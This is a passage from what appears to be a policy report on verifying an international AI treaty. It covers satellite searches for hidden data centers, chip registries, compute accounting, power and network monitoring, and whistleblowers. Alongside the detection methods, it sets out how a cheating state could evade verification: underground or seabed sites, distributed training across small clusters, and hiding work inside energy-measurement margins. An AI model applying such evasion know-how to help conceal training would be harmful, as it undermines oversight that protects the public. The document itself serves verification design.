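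The nuclear experience is most useful as a guide to what powers inspectors need. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) borrows the IAEA's practice of using satellite images to check a state's statements and plan inspections. Baker concludes that tips from national intelligence agencies appear irreplaceable for identifying suspect nuclear sites. Inspectors looking for a hidden data center would also need such tips, and the right to follow them up. In a two-party agreement, though, a tip about one state would come from its rival, and the accused state might suspect the rival of inventing it to get a look at a military base.

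Baker also finds that all the strongest nuclear systems grew out of weaker ones. The IAEA's first rules covered only research reactors, and governments at the time would have rejected short-notice inspections as a breach of sovereignty. The IAEA quickly made changes that needed only a majority vote, but changes that national legislatures had to ratify took years longer. An AI agreement could also start with a few declared data centers. But the Additional Protocol came 26 years after the standard safeguards agreement, and only after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear program, so the first AI treaty should already include the right to look for undeclared sites and a quick way to lower its computing limits.

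## Could a hidden data center be found from outside the country?

A right to visit undeclared sites is useful only if inspectors know where to go. State B could start by searching for state A's data centers with satellites, without asking permission. It would probably find a very large one that state A hadn't tried to hide. It would be much less likely to find a small or deliberately hidden one, and even a complete map of state A's data centers wouldn't show which models run in them.

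### What a data center shows

The research group Epoch AI keeps a public database of large AI data centers, which it studies through satellite images, permits and company statements. According to its *Methodology*, three features together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory. Cooling units, usually rectangular with fans on top, stand around the building or on its roof. Backup generators sit in rows along the walls. A substation connects the site to the electricity grid, although in some countries, including China, the substation is often inside its own building.

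The biggest data centers cover a lot of land. Epoch AI measured 0.39 square kilometers for xAI's Colossus in Memphis, 3.5 for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, and 11 for Meta's planned Hyperion campus in Louisiana. They also take a long time to build. The sites in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) took, or are projected to take, between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt, enough power for about a million American homes.

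Construction is a good time to look for a data center, because cleared land is visible even in free, low-resolution satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* follows a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Fenced construction yards were visible there in May 2024, five months before the developer announced the project. In April 2025 the developer said the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed that workers hadn't finished the foundations. Images of open foundations can also show where the rows of computers will go, before the roof hides the layout.

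Heat might help reveal a data center after the building is finished. The commercial satellite HotSat-2, launched in March 2026, takes thermal images with 3.5-meter pixels. Waste heat from chillers and substations would probably be visible at that resolution, but the Federation of American Scientists lists this as a subject for future research. Epoch AI already uses thermal images from drones to work out when a site has started operating, but State A could keep foreign drones out of its airspace.

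Finding a site is harder than studying a known one. The Federation of American Scientists considers ordinary satellite pictures poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch, since the main buildings can look like many others. Epoch AI usually starts with a news report, a company announcement or somebody else's database, though the lead doesn't have to be precise. After the *New York Times* reported on Amazon data centers in Mississippi, Epoch AI's researchers searched pictures of Madison County for freshly cleared land, then compared the buildings they found with an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. A military project wouldn't be publicized like this, so state B would need a different source for its first lead.

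### Estimating the number of chips

Once analysts have found a site, they can estimate how much computing it can do. Nearly all the electricity a data center uses becomes heat, so the cooling equipment has to be roughly in proportion to the computers. Epoch AI compared the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and found that the number and size of a unit's fans are good guides to how much heat it can remove. Its researchers count the units, add up their capacity, and use the total to estimate the power of the computing equipment.

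One building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model gives them a total capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly what a permit for the building implies.

An analyst can then estimate how many chips a site could hold by dividing its power by the amount each chip needs. Suppose the computing equipment at a site uses 100 MW. A server with eight H100 chips is rated at 10.2 kW, or about 1.28 kW per chip. Epoch AI adds 14% for other computing equipment, which brings the total to about 1.45 kW per chip. The site could therefore hold around 69,000 H100s.

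Epoch AI warns that the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice what its model predicts, so the site in this example might hold between 34,000 and 138,000 chips. The errors were smaller where Epoch AI had another figure to compare with, and the model's predictions fell between 77% and 118% of that figure. But the researchers had used some of the same figures to adjust the model, so it might be less accurate on unfamiliar sites.

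Analysts can also misidentify the equipment. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips draw more power in the same space.

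The estimate also depends on the type of chip, which Epoch AI often infers from the owner's known purchases. State B might not know who owned a secret site, let alone which chips the owner had bought.

As of December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. In November 2025 the figure was about 15%. The remaining capacity isn't necessarily hidden, because the group concentrates on the largest and newest sites, mostly in the United States. But the database is far from complete, even though most of the companies in it don't hide their data centers. National intelligence agencies have better satellites and other sources, and the public doesn't know how much more they can find.

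### How small can a site be before it disappears?

Koopmanschap and Barten compared data centers of different sizes with the ordinary buildings around them. The table gives their figures, except for the largest site's power draw, which is extrapolated from their rate of about 1 kW per H100-equivalent.

| H100-equivalents | Power draw | Cooling | Similar sites | Chance of finding it if nobody hides it |
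|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 MW | The same large equipment as below, in greater numbers | Fewer than at 10 MW | Good |
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide, plus factories, cryptocurrency mines and large hospitals | Fairly good |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Between about 1,325 and 30,000 data centers, plus hospitals, hotels and cold stores | Much lower |
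| 100 | About 100 kW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000 to 30,000 data centers, plus ordinary businesses, which number in the millions in the US alone | Very low |

Cooling accounts for most of the difference in detectability between data centers with 10,000 and 1,000 H100-equivalents. Cooling towers make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 MW. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have one, compared with 3% of smaller buildings. A data center with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs only about 2,000 square meters, so a bank of tall cooling towers next to such a small building would look out of place.

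A data center with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or a supermarket. One with 100 fits in a 12-meter container, and its cooling units look like the ones on 43% of American commercial buildings. Aircraft can take sharper pictures than satellites, and from better angles, but both show only the outside.

Koopmanschap and Barten support this reasoning with results from a program by Joshua Clymer that tries to distinguish data centers from other buildings in satellite images. It found every data center above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. Because the sample included only four smaller data centers, the real detection limit could be well above or below 10 MW.

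A search would also produce false alarms. The United States has about 5.9 million commercial buildings. If a classifier wrongly flagged one in a thousand, analysts would have about 5,900 false alarms to check.

Koopmanschap and Barten warn that their figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents comes from a single piece of open research. That research shows that a site of that size can be detected, but doesn't establish the minimum detectable size. Researchers who tried harder might find smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may already do so.

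State A's military model took 29,000 chips to train, which would draw about 29 MW at the table's rate and more with generous cooling. If state A put them all in one ordinary building, state B would have a good chance of finding it. State B might lose that advantage within a year, because even at the slowest rate of progress considered earlier, the same training would then need only 9,700 chips, just below the size at which detection becomes difficult.

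Chips are also becoming more efficient. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the site now has 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 MW for its computing equipment, or about 1.2 kW per H100-equivalent. It projects 904,000 H100-equivalents and 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028, or 0.44 kW each. At that rate, a 10 MW building could hold about 23,000 H100-equivalents. A site whose cooling and power equipment looks the same in satellite pictures could therefore do more than twice as much computing as it could today.

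### When the owner is hiding it

All these estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if somebody is, other countries can't rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think 100,000 would be difficult to conceal. They describe the whole range as very uncertain because researchers have barely studied deliberate concealment.

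State A's 29,000 chips fall inside this range. If state B searched and found nothing, it could be fairly confident that it hadn't missed a large, ordinary-looking data center in state A, but much less confident that it hadn't missed a deliberately hidden one.

Putting a data center underground hides the building and most of its equipment from cameras. The site still needs power and a way to get rid of heat. It also requires excavation, but excavation happens for many ordinary reasons. Seismic sensors can sometimes detect underground machinery, but only from nearby, so Koopmanschap and Barten treat them as a way to check a suspected site rather than to search a country.

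The sea is a less practical hiding place. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, considered a seabed training site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, drawing 150 to 200 MW. In most coastal waters, currents would spread the heat so widely that any surface warming would be smaller than natural temperature changes. Underwater microphones might pick up the hum of the electrical equipment, but probably only within about 5 to 20 km, so they would usually have to be inside state A's territorial waters, which extend 22 km from the coast. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations make a similar hum.

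Building the site would be much easier to notice. It would need large pressure-resistant containers and a heavy power cable. Only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the right kind of power cable. Satellites can follow those ships and watch the shipyards.

A data center on the seabed would also be hard to repair. When Meta trained one of its Llama 3 models on 16,384 H100s, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Technicians often have to fix such faults by hand. Teague and colleagues therefore think a state would be more likely to use an underground site or one that resembled an ordinary industrial building. Either might be easier to detect once running, but building it would attract less attention.

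A state could also keep the site out of the grid's records by generating electricity there, but large generators can be visible. In April 2025, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus site, where the company had permission for only 15 temporary ones. But more data centers may soon have their own power plants for legitimate reasons, so turbines alone wouldn't make a site suspicious.

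### What electricity records could add

Electricity records could reveal much smaller clusters than satellites can, if state B had access to the records and could trust them. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) examines clusters of as few as 16 H100s, enough to hold one copy of the trillion-weight model in the earlier example. Including servers and cooling, 16 H100s working hard use about 26 kW, roughly as much as 20 American households.

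Data centers also use electricity day and night, while most businesses use less when they're closed. Parshall compared each building's average use with its peak. Among 796 buildings that averaged more than 50 kW, only six typically had an average above 90% of their peak. A utility could pick out customers like these and ask what they were doing.

Utilities have found illegal loads of about this size before. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing large amounts of electricity. The utility, BC Hydro, compared the power leaving its local lines with the power its customers' meters recorded, and used the difference to estimate where the thefts were. Parshall estimates that there were about 4,000 sites at the peak, each using 20 to 40 kW. BC Hydro eventually reduced annual theft by more than 80%.

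This is encouraging for a government looking for secret clusters run by private companies in its own country. It is much less encouraging for state B, because the records it needs belong to utilities that state A owns or regulates. If state A is hiding the data center, it can alter the records or leave the site out of them. Parshall assumes that the measurements are trustworthy and doesn't deal with off-grid power. A cluster that shares a meter with a much larger user may also go undetected.

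Electricity records would therefore be useful to state B mainly if the agreement gave it a way to confirm them, such as meters that state A couldn't tamper with. Even then, the records would only give state B a list of places worth visiting. The list might be short for a cluster of 20,000 H100s, which would draw about 32 MW. Parshall estimates that only about fifty industrial sites in the United States use enough electricity to hide that load.

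### Training spread over several sites

Developers normally keep all the chips for a training run close together, because the chips constantly exchange updates to the model. Newer methods let separate sites train their own copies and combine the results only occasionally, over an ordinary internet connection. Rahman (2026) points out in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that if each site is small enough, its heat and power use will not distinguish it from its neighbors.

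Spreading the work out is inefficient. The copies of the model drift apart between updates, so combining them wastes some of the computing. Each site also has limited memory, so the developer may have to train a smaller model than it wants, and train it for longer to compensate. In Rahman's simulations, a run of 10²⁵ operations costs about three times as much when it's spread over many small sites. A distributed run of 10²⁶ operations, the size of state A's, requires more than a hundred times as much hardware spending as the smaller distributed run.

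Nobody has publicly tested these methods at such a scale. The largest run that Rahman cites used about 5 × 10²³ operations, about 1/200 of state A's. Estimates of how many sites a larger run would use depend heavily on the assumptions. Rahman's cheapest arrangement for 10²⁶ operations has about 4,700 sites. Parshall used a modified version of the same simulator, assumed faster connections, and got between about 120 and 300.

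Each additional hidden site gives searchers another chance to find one. Suppose 130 small clusters are hidden among 235,000 possible buildings, which is Parshall's estimate for the United States. Inspectors who picked buildings at random would have to visit about 5,300 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one cluster. With only 13 clusters, they would have to visit about 48,000. Both figures assume that inspectors never overlook a cluster and that the country lets them into thousands of buildings.

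Finding one cluster might not expose the rest. Rahman notes that a regulator might be unable to prove that the cluster was part of a larger training run. Rahman also expects internet monitoring to be of little use, and has more confidence in chip tracking, whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work.

Scher and Thiergart warn that several groups of, say, 5,000 chips could carry out a large training run together. A state might therefore not need hundreds of tiny clusters, and inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* suggests that if distributed training keeps improving, the physical signs of frontier training could fade within a decade. This would make satellite searches less effective even if satellites improved.

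### Which model is running?

State A may not need a hidden building. It could train the military model on declared chips, as in the earlier example, in a data center that state B already knows about. The roof, fans and substation would look the same as before. Analysts can count the fans in a satellite picture but can't tell how fast they are turning, so they can estimate the site's computing capacity but not how much of it is in use.

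Outside observers may not know who is using a data center even when they know where it is. Google's Omaha site is publicly known, and Epoch AI has estimated its chips, power and cost, but lists its user as "Google DeepMind (speculative)". Cloud companies also rent computers to AI developers under contracts that are often secret, so a change of user may leave no visible sign.

A meter on the site's power supply could also reveal AI training. During training, chips typically alternate between computing and exchanging updates about once a second, which makes their power use rise and fall in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a program that looks for this rhythm. In simulated power readings, the program caught at least 96% of training runs that the operator wasn't trying to hide, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Other machinery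 with a similar rhythm could also set off an alarm.

The meter would have to be at the data center, so state A would have to agree to it. It also wouldn't identify the model, and it would help little after training had finished. If state A copied its military model onto two servers in a declared data center, those servers would be answering questions, just as the servers around them were, and would add about 26 kW to a load of many megawatts.

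## Could chip records and accounts of computing use reveal an undeclared model?

State B could also look for an undeclared model by tracking AI chips and how they are used. A record of where every chip went after it left the factory might reveal a stock large enough to equip a hidden site. At sites state B already knows about, an account of the work the chips did might reveal a training run missing from the declaration. Both methods are much better at detecting a secret model's training than its later use.

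### Following the chips from the factory

Chip tracking is realistic because few plants can make advanced AI chips. TSMC makes almost all of the processors and has no rival of comparable scale in the advanced packaging used in frontier AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for such chips is infeasible today. Inspectors posted at a handful of plants could therefore count nearly every new chip.

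Inspectors could also check a plant's reported chip count against its deliveries of parts. Epoch AI already estimates the world's quarterly supply of wafers, packaging and high-bandwidth memory, and how much of that supply AI chips use. If a plant reported 100,000 finished chips after receiving memory for 120,000, inspectors would want to know where the remaining memory went.

An agreement between the United States and China would also have to cover Chinese chip plants. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Huawei now supplies more of China's AI computing power than Nvidia does, based on the chips' rated speeds.

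Each chip would get a registry entry with an identity number, an owner and a location. The owner would update the entry whenever the chip moved, until the chip was destroyed. Baker and colleagues propose having inspectors verify a random sample of entries, and perhaps exempting people who own only a few chips. Sampling detects large diversions much more easily than small ones. Suppose state A registers a million chips and secretly moves 29,000 of them, enough to train the military model, to a hidden site. Inspectors who check about 100 randomly chosen chips have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If state A moves only the 16 chips that hold a finished copy, inspectors would have to check about 170,000 chips for the same chance.

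State B could make these checks in person, much as inspectors did under the START treaties. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work says that such visits could begin almost immediately with current technology. State B could instead check remotely, by having several servers send a chip a message and time its reply. No signal travels more than 300 km in a millisecond, so if the message and reply take 4 milliseconds in total, the chip is at most 600 km from the server.

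Remote checks of this kind could show that a chip had left the country, but probably not that it had moved from a commercial data center to a military base in the next town. They also depend on a secret key inside the chip to prove that the reply came from that chip. MIRI warns that a well-resourced attacker could extract the key and let another device answer from the declared address.

A more drastic option is a chip that slows down unless it regularly receives a new license. Hidden and smuggled chips would soon become useless, even if nobody found them. But whoever issued the licenses could cripple a rival's computers by withholding them. The chips would also have to be tamper-proof, which Baker and colleagues regard as a major unsolved problem.

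### The chips that nobody has traced

A new registry would begin with millions of chips already in use. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's estimate, based on data through the end of 2025, of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of them, or 78%, to the companies that owned them. These figures appear to be in H100-equivalents rather than physical chips, because Epoch AI puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents and a quarter of the world total.

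Of the remaining 4.5 million, 1.12 million belong to Chinese customers, whom Epoch AI doesn't break down by company. The other 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners.

Even the 15.7 million are "traced" only loosely, because Epoch AI had no list of serial numbers. For the biggest buyers of Nvidia chips, Epoch AI started from Nvidia's statements that its top four or five customers bring in about half of its data center revenue. Epoch AI then divided that revenue among those customers using analysts' estimates, and adjusted the results slightly to fit the companies' capital spending.

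Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the 4.5 million, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The true maximum is probably far lower, because the untraced chips are unlikely to have a single owner, let alone be in one place. But even a small fraction of them would be enough for a serious violation. Parshall calculates that about 20,000 H100s, or 2% of the unexplained million, could finish a training run of 10²⁷ operations in two years if they ran constantly.

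The bound could also be too low. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* doesn't track smaller chipmakers, and the top of the 90% range for most of its estimates is about twice the bottom. The ownership figures leave out unsold stock and smuggled chips. Epoch AI cites a very uncertain estimate by Grunewald and Fist that smugglers brought more than 100,000 Nvidia A100s and H100s into China in 2024. Reports suggest at least tens of thousands more in 2025. Smuggling on that scale wouldn't bring China close to the American total, but a year of it could supply three sites the size of state A's.

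The bound's largest weakness is the assumption that companies with known chips aren't hiding any of them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* records who owns the chips, but not where they are or who uses them. If a government and one of its big cloud companies cooperated on a secret project, every chip the project used could count as traced.

For the same reason, a registry of owners would reveal little about OpenAI or Anthropic, which rent nearly all their computing from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes audits of cloud companies to fill this gap. Each cloud company would calculate from its logs and billing records how much computing each customer received, and auditors would check the totals against those records. Cloud companies would have to pool the results, since a customer could split a large job among several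 of them.

### Balancing the books of a known site

In compute accounting, inspectors estimate how much work a site's chips did, subtract the workloads the operator declared, and investigate the remainder. Nuclear inspectors do similar bookkeeping at declared plants.

Suppose state A has declared a site with a million H100-equivalents. Each can do 10¹⁵ operations a second but achieves 40% of that in practice. Over 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds), the site performs 10⁶ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ operations, or about 3.11 × 10²⁷. The declared workloads in this table are invented.

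| Entry | Operations over 90 days |
|---|---|
| Total work done by the chips | 3.11 × 10²⁷ |
| Declared training of a new public model | 1.20 × 10²⁷ |
| Declared research experiments | 0.60 × 10²⁷ |
| Declared answers to customers' requests | 1.28 × 10²⁷ |
| Remainder | 0.03 × 10²⁷ |

The remainder is about 1% of the total, so the inspectors have no grounds to accuse anyone if their estimate of the total could be wrong by 1%. But 1% of this site's work is 3 × 10²⁵ operations, three times the threshold of 10²⁵ above which the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. The inspectors would need an error below about 0.3% to notice a run of 10²⁵ operations.

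State A's military model took 10²⁶ operations, which would stand out if state A did them all in a single quarter. But state A could train the model more slowly, using 1% of the site's computing work each quarter, and finish in just under ten months. Random measurement errors tend to cancel out over that time, which would help the inspectors, but a constant error in their method would not cancel out.

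Developers rarely publish how much computing their largest training runs use, so the size of a frontier run has to be estimated from their total computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and that Anthropic probably had more than a million. A run using between a tenth and a half of OpenAI's capacity for 90 days would take between 5 × 10²⁶ and 2.6 × 10²⁷ operations. A 1% error would hide 1/17 of the smaller figure, or 1/85 of the larger, so State A couldn't secretly train a model at today's frontier this way in one quarter. But if the computing needed for a given ability falls 10-fold a year, the same 1% would be enough in about 15 to 23 months.

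### Why a 1% error is optimistic

The 40% utilization figure is the least certain number in the example. If the true figure were 41%, the site would have done 2.5% more work, or almost 8 × 10²⁵ extra operations. Baker and colleagues note that utilization can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the job, the hardware and the programmers' skill, and that nobody has a simple way to measure it from outside. They describe three ways around the problem.

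One method is to count the hours the chips were active and assume that the operator ran its declared work efficiently. If the inspectors think 40% efficiency is the best anyone can achieve, they can calculate how many hours the declared work should have taken. But if state A's engineers secretly reach 44%, they finish the work in 9% less time and can use the spare hours for something else. At the example site, those hours would be enough to train the military model three times. Inspectors could also wrongly suspect an honest operator that reached only 36%, because its declared work would explain only 90% of its hours.

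The inspectors could instead measure the chips' energy use and convert it into a number of operations. The third approach is to check that the site's power use and data traffic follow the pattern expected from each declared job. Measuring energy and traffic requires instruments that state A can't tamper with, and state A might also find ways to fake the pattern.

### What power readings can establish

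The energy a chip uses per operation varies widely, and the operator controls much of the variation. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured between 0.79 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation on Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100. Even with the number format fixed, energy use ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, mostly because some data make more of the chip's transistors switch than others.

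A cheat can exploit this range. State A runs its declared work on data that cost 1.10 picojoules per operation. The inspectors, who see only the total energy, must allow for the possibility that the work cost 2.19. State A can then spend the difference on hidden operations, which may cost as little as 0.51 picojoules each. In symbols, the energy limit is

hidden operations ≤ [(2.19 − 1.10) × declared operations + spare overhead energy] / 0.51

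where the energies are in picojoules, and the spare overhead is the uncertainty about what the chip uses when it isn't computing. The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free.

The table gives the worst case under both limits. The last column applies the results to the example site, whose chips could do 7.8 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days at full speed. That column is only an illustration, because the experiments used single chips and how to extend the calculation to a whole site is still an open question.

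| What state B knows besides the total energy | Most that state A could hide, as a share of full capacity | At the example site |
|---|---|---|
| How much declared work ran, and in what number format | 1.16 | 9 × 10²⁷ |
| Also what the declared work costs in energy, from re-running it | 0.34 | 2.6 × 10²⁷ |
| Also that the hidden work resembles a language model the researchers tested | 0.071 | 5.5 × 10²⁶ |
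| Also that the chips never cooled down between jobs | 0.059 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ |

The first share exceeds 1 because hidden work could use a simpler number format that runs twice as fast. These are theoretical limits, and a real cheat might not reach them. In a test, Kimpson and colleagues hid work amounting to up to 41% of a chip's capacity without using more energy than an honest run could have. Even in the most favorable row, the hidden capacity is four times what the military model needs. The last three rows also require state B to know the chips' clock speed. No deployable method can yet establish that speed, and re-running the work hardly helps without it.

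Power readings are more useful for recognizing the rhythm of training than for measuring the amount of work. Kimpson and colleagues tried eight ways of disguising that rhythm in simulations. The most effective, varying the amount of work in each step, hid training in up to 73% of five-minute readings. Over a full day, however, their program still detected at least 87% of the disguised runs. In small experiments, the disguise also increased the computing needed to get an equally good model by 93% to 267%.

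In those simulations, the secret run was the site's main job and accounted for 90% of the computing load. The normal background included several smaller training runs, at just over 1% each. A secret run that used 1% of the example site would look like one of these, so the program's high detection rate doesn't apply to it.

A sensor on each chip could detect much smaller runs. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports a test with a coil that measures the current into a single chip. A program learned to recognize the permitted work, in this case idling and answering requests, and raised an alarm at anything else. It flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways.

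This method would suit a site where the operator has promised not to train any models. But if the operator secretly trains a model while the inspectors record the permitted work, the program may treat training as normal and miss it later, without any sign of the error.

### Taps, repeats and logs

Power sensors measure a chip's activity from outside, while network taps record the data passing along a cable. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a design in which taps compute timestamped digital fingerprints of all traffic in and out of a data center. The inspectors keep only the fingerprints. If they later ask about a particular hour, the operator must show that its declared work produces exactly the traffic fingerprinted in that hour.

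A secret model is of little use unless its weights or answers leave the building, and sending out either would create network traffic that the declared work can't explain. Someone could still carry the weights out on a drive, so the site would also need cameras and searches. Taps between chips would reveal more about what happens inside, but Baker and colleagues point out that manufacturers often build those connections into the same package as the chips. Tapping them all would mean redesigning some of the most advanced hardware in the data center. Inspectors would also need either unencrypted traffic or the decryption key.

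State A could also cheat by inventing a harmless job to cover the hours spent on its military model. To catch this, inspectors would pick random segments of the declared training, re-run them on computers that both sides guard, and compare the results. If 1% of the declared segments are fake, re-running about 300 of them gives a 95% chance of catching at least one.

The operator could defeat this test by writing a program that appears to train a model but loads weights prepared in advance, or by padding the declared program with calculations that the real one never performed. Baker and colleagues suggest defenses such as making the operator process its data in a random order it can't choose, but researchers have tested these defenses only in limited experiments. Repeating declared work also can't uncover an undeclared job unless another instrument shows that some chip time is unaccounted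 for.

The chips' own logs could be the most exact record. Each chip would sign a certificate recording which program, data and model it had used, and would not start with software that might skip the certificate. In principle, this would leave almost no margin of error, but Baker and colleagues doubt that current AI chips are secure enough. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's comparable security features, and a state that wants to cheat may control the chip's maker. Replacing 4 million H100s with safer chips would cost about $120 billion at $30,000 each.

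| Instrument | Best use in the account | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power meter for a site or rack | Spotting large training runs | Poor at measuring the amount of work | Meters exist, but researchers have tested the analysis only in simulations and on single chips |
| Current sensor on each chip | Spotting training at a site that has promised to do none | A cheat can corrupt the baseline | One laboratory test; the example site would need a million sensors |
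| Network tap | Tying declared work to real traffic | Taps outside the servers miss much of what happens between chips | Designs and proposals |
| Re-running samples | Catching invented or altered jobs | Misses jobs that nobody declared | Needs a jointly guarded cluster and better defenses against faked records |
| On-chip logs | The most exact record of each job | A state may be able to break the chip's security | Basic versions exist, but not ones that a rival should trust |

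These instruments work better together. A tap makes it harder to leave a job out of the records, rerunning jobs makes it harder to invent one, and power sensors don't rely on the operator's chips or software. Baker and colleagues still conclude that methods outside the chip suit agreements that can tolerate a small undeclared share of computing. That share becomes more dangerous each year because data centers are growing and models need less computing to train.

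### Why secret use is harder to catch than secret training

AI models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for every token, and using the finished model takes about two. The military model in the example has a trillion weights, so its 10²⁶ operations of training would cover about 17 trillion tokens.

Suppose 300 officers each use the finished model for 100,000 tokens a day, about the length of a novel. Together they need 6 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, or 5.4 × 10²¹ over 90 days, which is less than two millionths of the example site's computing. At that rate, they would take more than 4,500 years to use as much computing as the training did.

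Even very wide use of the model could fall within a 1% accounting error. If all 1.3 million people who have used the Pentagon's general AI platform relied on the model this heavily, their use would require 2.3 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, or about 0.75% of the site's work. Accounting would detect use on an industrial scale, such as a million AI agents each handling a million tokens a day, which would make up almost 6% of the site's work. Accounting would miss the removal of a declared model's safeguards, which in the earlier example took a thousandth of the operations used in the original training, or 0.003% of the site's work in one quarter.

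Running a finished model does not produce the other signs of training either. MIRI suggests preventing large training runs by limiting the speed of the connections between chips, but a finished model on two servers needs no fast connections to the rest of the site. Its power use also lacks the regular pattern of training.

Checking what the chips computed might reveal an undeclared model even when measuring how much they computed does not. Baker and colleagues think that network taps and on-chip logs might cover even small-scale use, but that power sensors probably can't. Suppose state A disguises the officers' requests as ordinary requests to a declared model, and the example site only answers requests. Inspectors who re-ran 1.7 million randomly chosen answers would have a 95% chance of including at least one from the undeclared model. If each answer were 1,000 tokens long, re-running them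 would take 16 chips about a week.

Rerunning an honestly reported request would have to produce an identical answer almost every time. If one in 100,000 honest answers differed because of rounding or a faulty chip, inspectors would face about 17 false alarms for every few real violations. Baker and colleagues believe exact repetition is feasible if operators use whole-number arithmetic and record every random choice. State A would also have to store users' requests until the inspectors had chosen their sample, which neither its companies nor their customers would welcome.

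### If military clusters are exempt

These methods can't cover chips that inspectors aren't allowed to monitor. In the exemption imagined earlier, state A withdraws 5,000 chips from monitoring for three years for its armed forces. At 40% utilization, those chips could train the military model in about 19 months, with nearly half of the exemption period left over.

An exemption could also weaken the accounts of commercial sites, because armed forces rent computing from the same companies as everyone else. If state A could mark some of the work at the example site as classified, it could attribute all 3 × 10²⁵ unexplained operations to that work, and inspectors wouldn't be allowed to check.

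State B might accept a closed military cluster if the agreement limited its size. Inspectors could count the chips as they went in and assume that every one was training a forbidden model. State A could then have only about 800 exempt chips if a year's work had to stay below 10²⁵ operations. But serving all 1.3 million people in the example would take about 7,500 chips, and a cluster that size could train the military model in about 13 months. A limit that rules out secret training would therefore also rule out much of the ordinary use the armed forces want the chips for.

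Chips designed only to run finished models might ease this conflict, and MIRI recommends developing them. Today's inference chips would probably be inefficient at training, but a determined state might train models on them anyway. Chips that couldn't train models at all would let state B worry less about a large military cluster, though state A could still use them to run any model it had trained elsewhere and copied onto the closed network.

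## Could people or the results of a model's work give it away?

Counting chips gives little information about a finished model on two servers, but people have to install, maintain and use the model. Any of them might reveal it to state B, deliberately or by accident. The model's work might also attract attention, for example if state A's scientists solved a problem that no known model could solve.

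Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists eight mechanisms for dealing with covert projects, in rough order of priority: whistleblowers, intelligence gathering on known suspects, intelligence gathering to find unknown ones, interviews, international search warrants, public orders from leaders to comply, lie detection and sting operations. The paper is about a treaty that would halt much AI research, but most of the mechanisms would work the same way against an undeclared model. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the most effective.

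Baker and colleagues also include whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence in their verification plan. All three rely on secrets being hard to keep in a large group. They need little new technology, so states could start using them well before anyone had built trustworthy chip monitors.

### Who would know about a hidden model?

Frontier models have taken many people to build. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in developers' papers and found 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. The companies define "contributor" differently, and the lists probably leave out the people who built and maintained the data centers.

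The table adapts Baker and colleagues' list of potential witnesses to state A's military model. The officers are an addition.

| Person | What they could report | What they might not know |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher or engineer | The model exists, what it can do and roughly how the project trained it | Whether state A declared it |
| Official who ordered or approved it | State A left it off the declaration on purpose | Technical details |
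| Data center builder or technician | Where the chips are and how many there are | What the chips compute |
| Supplier, or finance or procurement clerk | Deliveries, payments and false company names | What the equipment is for |
| Officer who uses the model | What it does in practice | Where it came from, and whether state A declared it |

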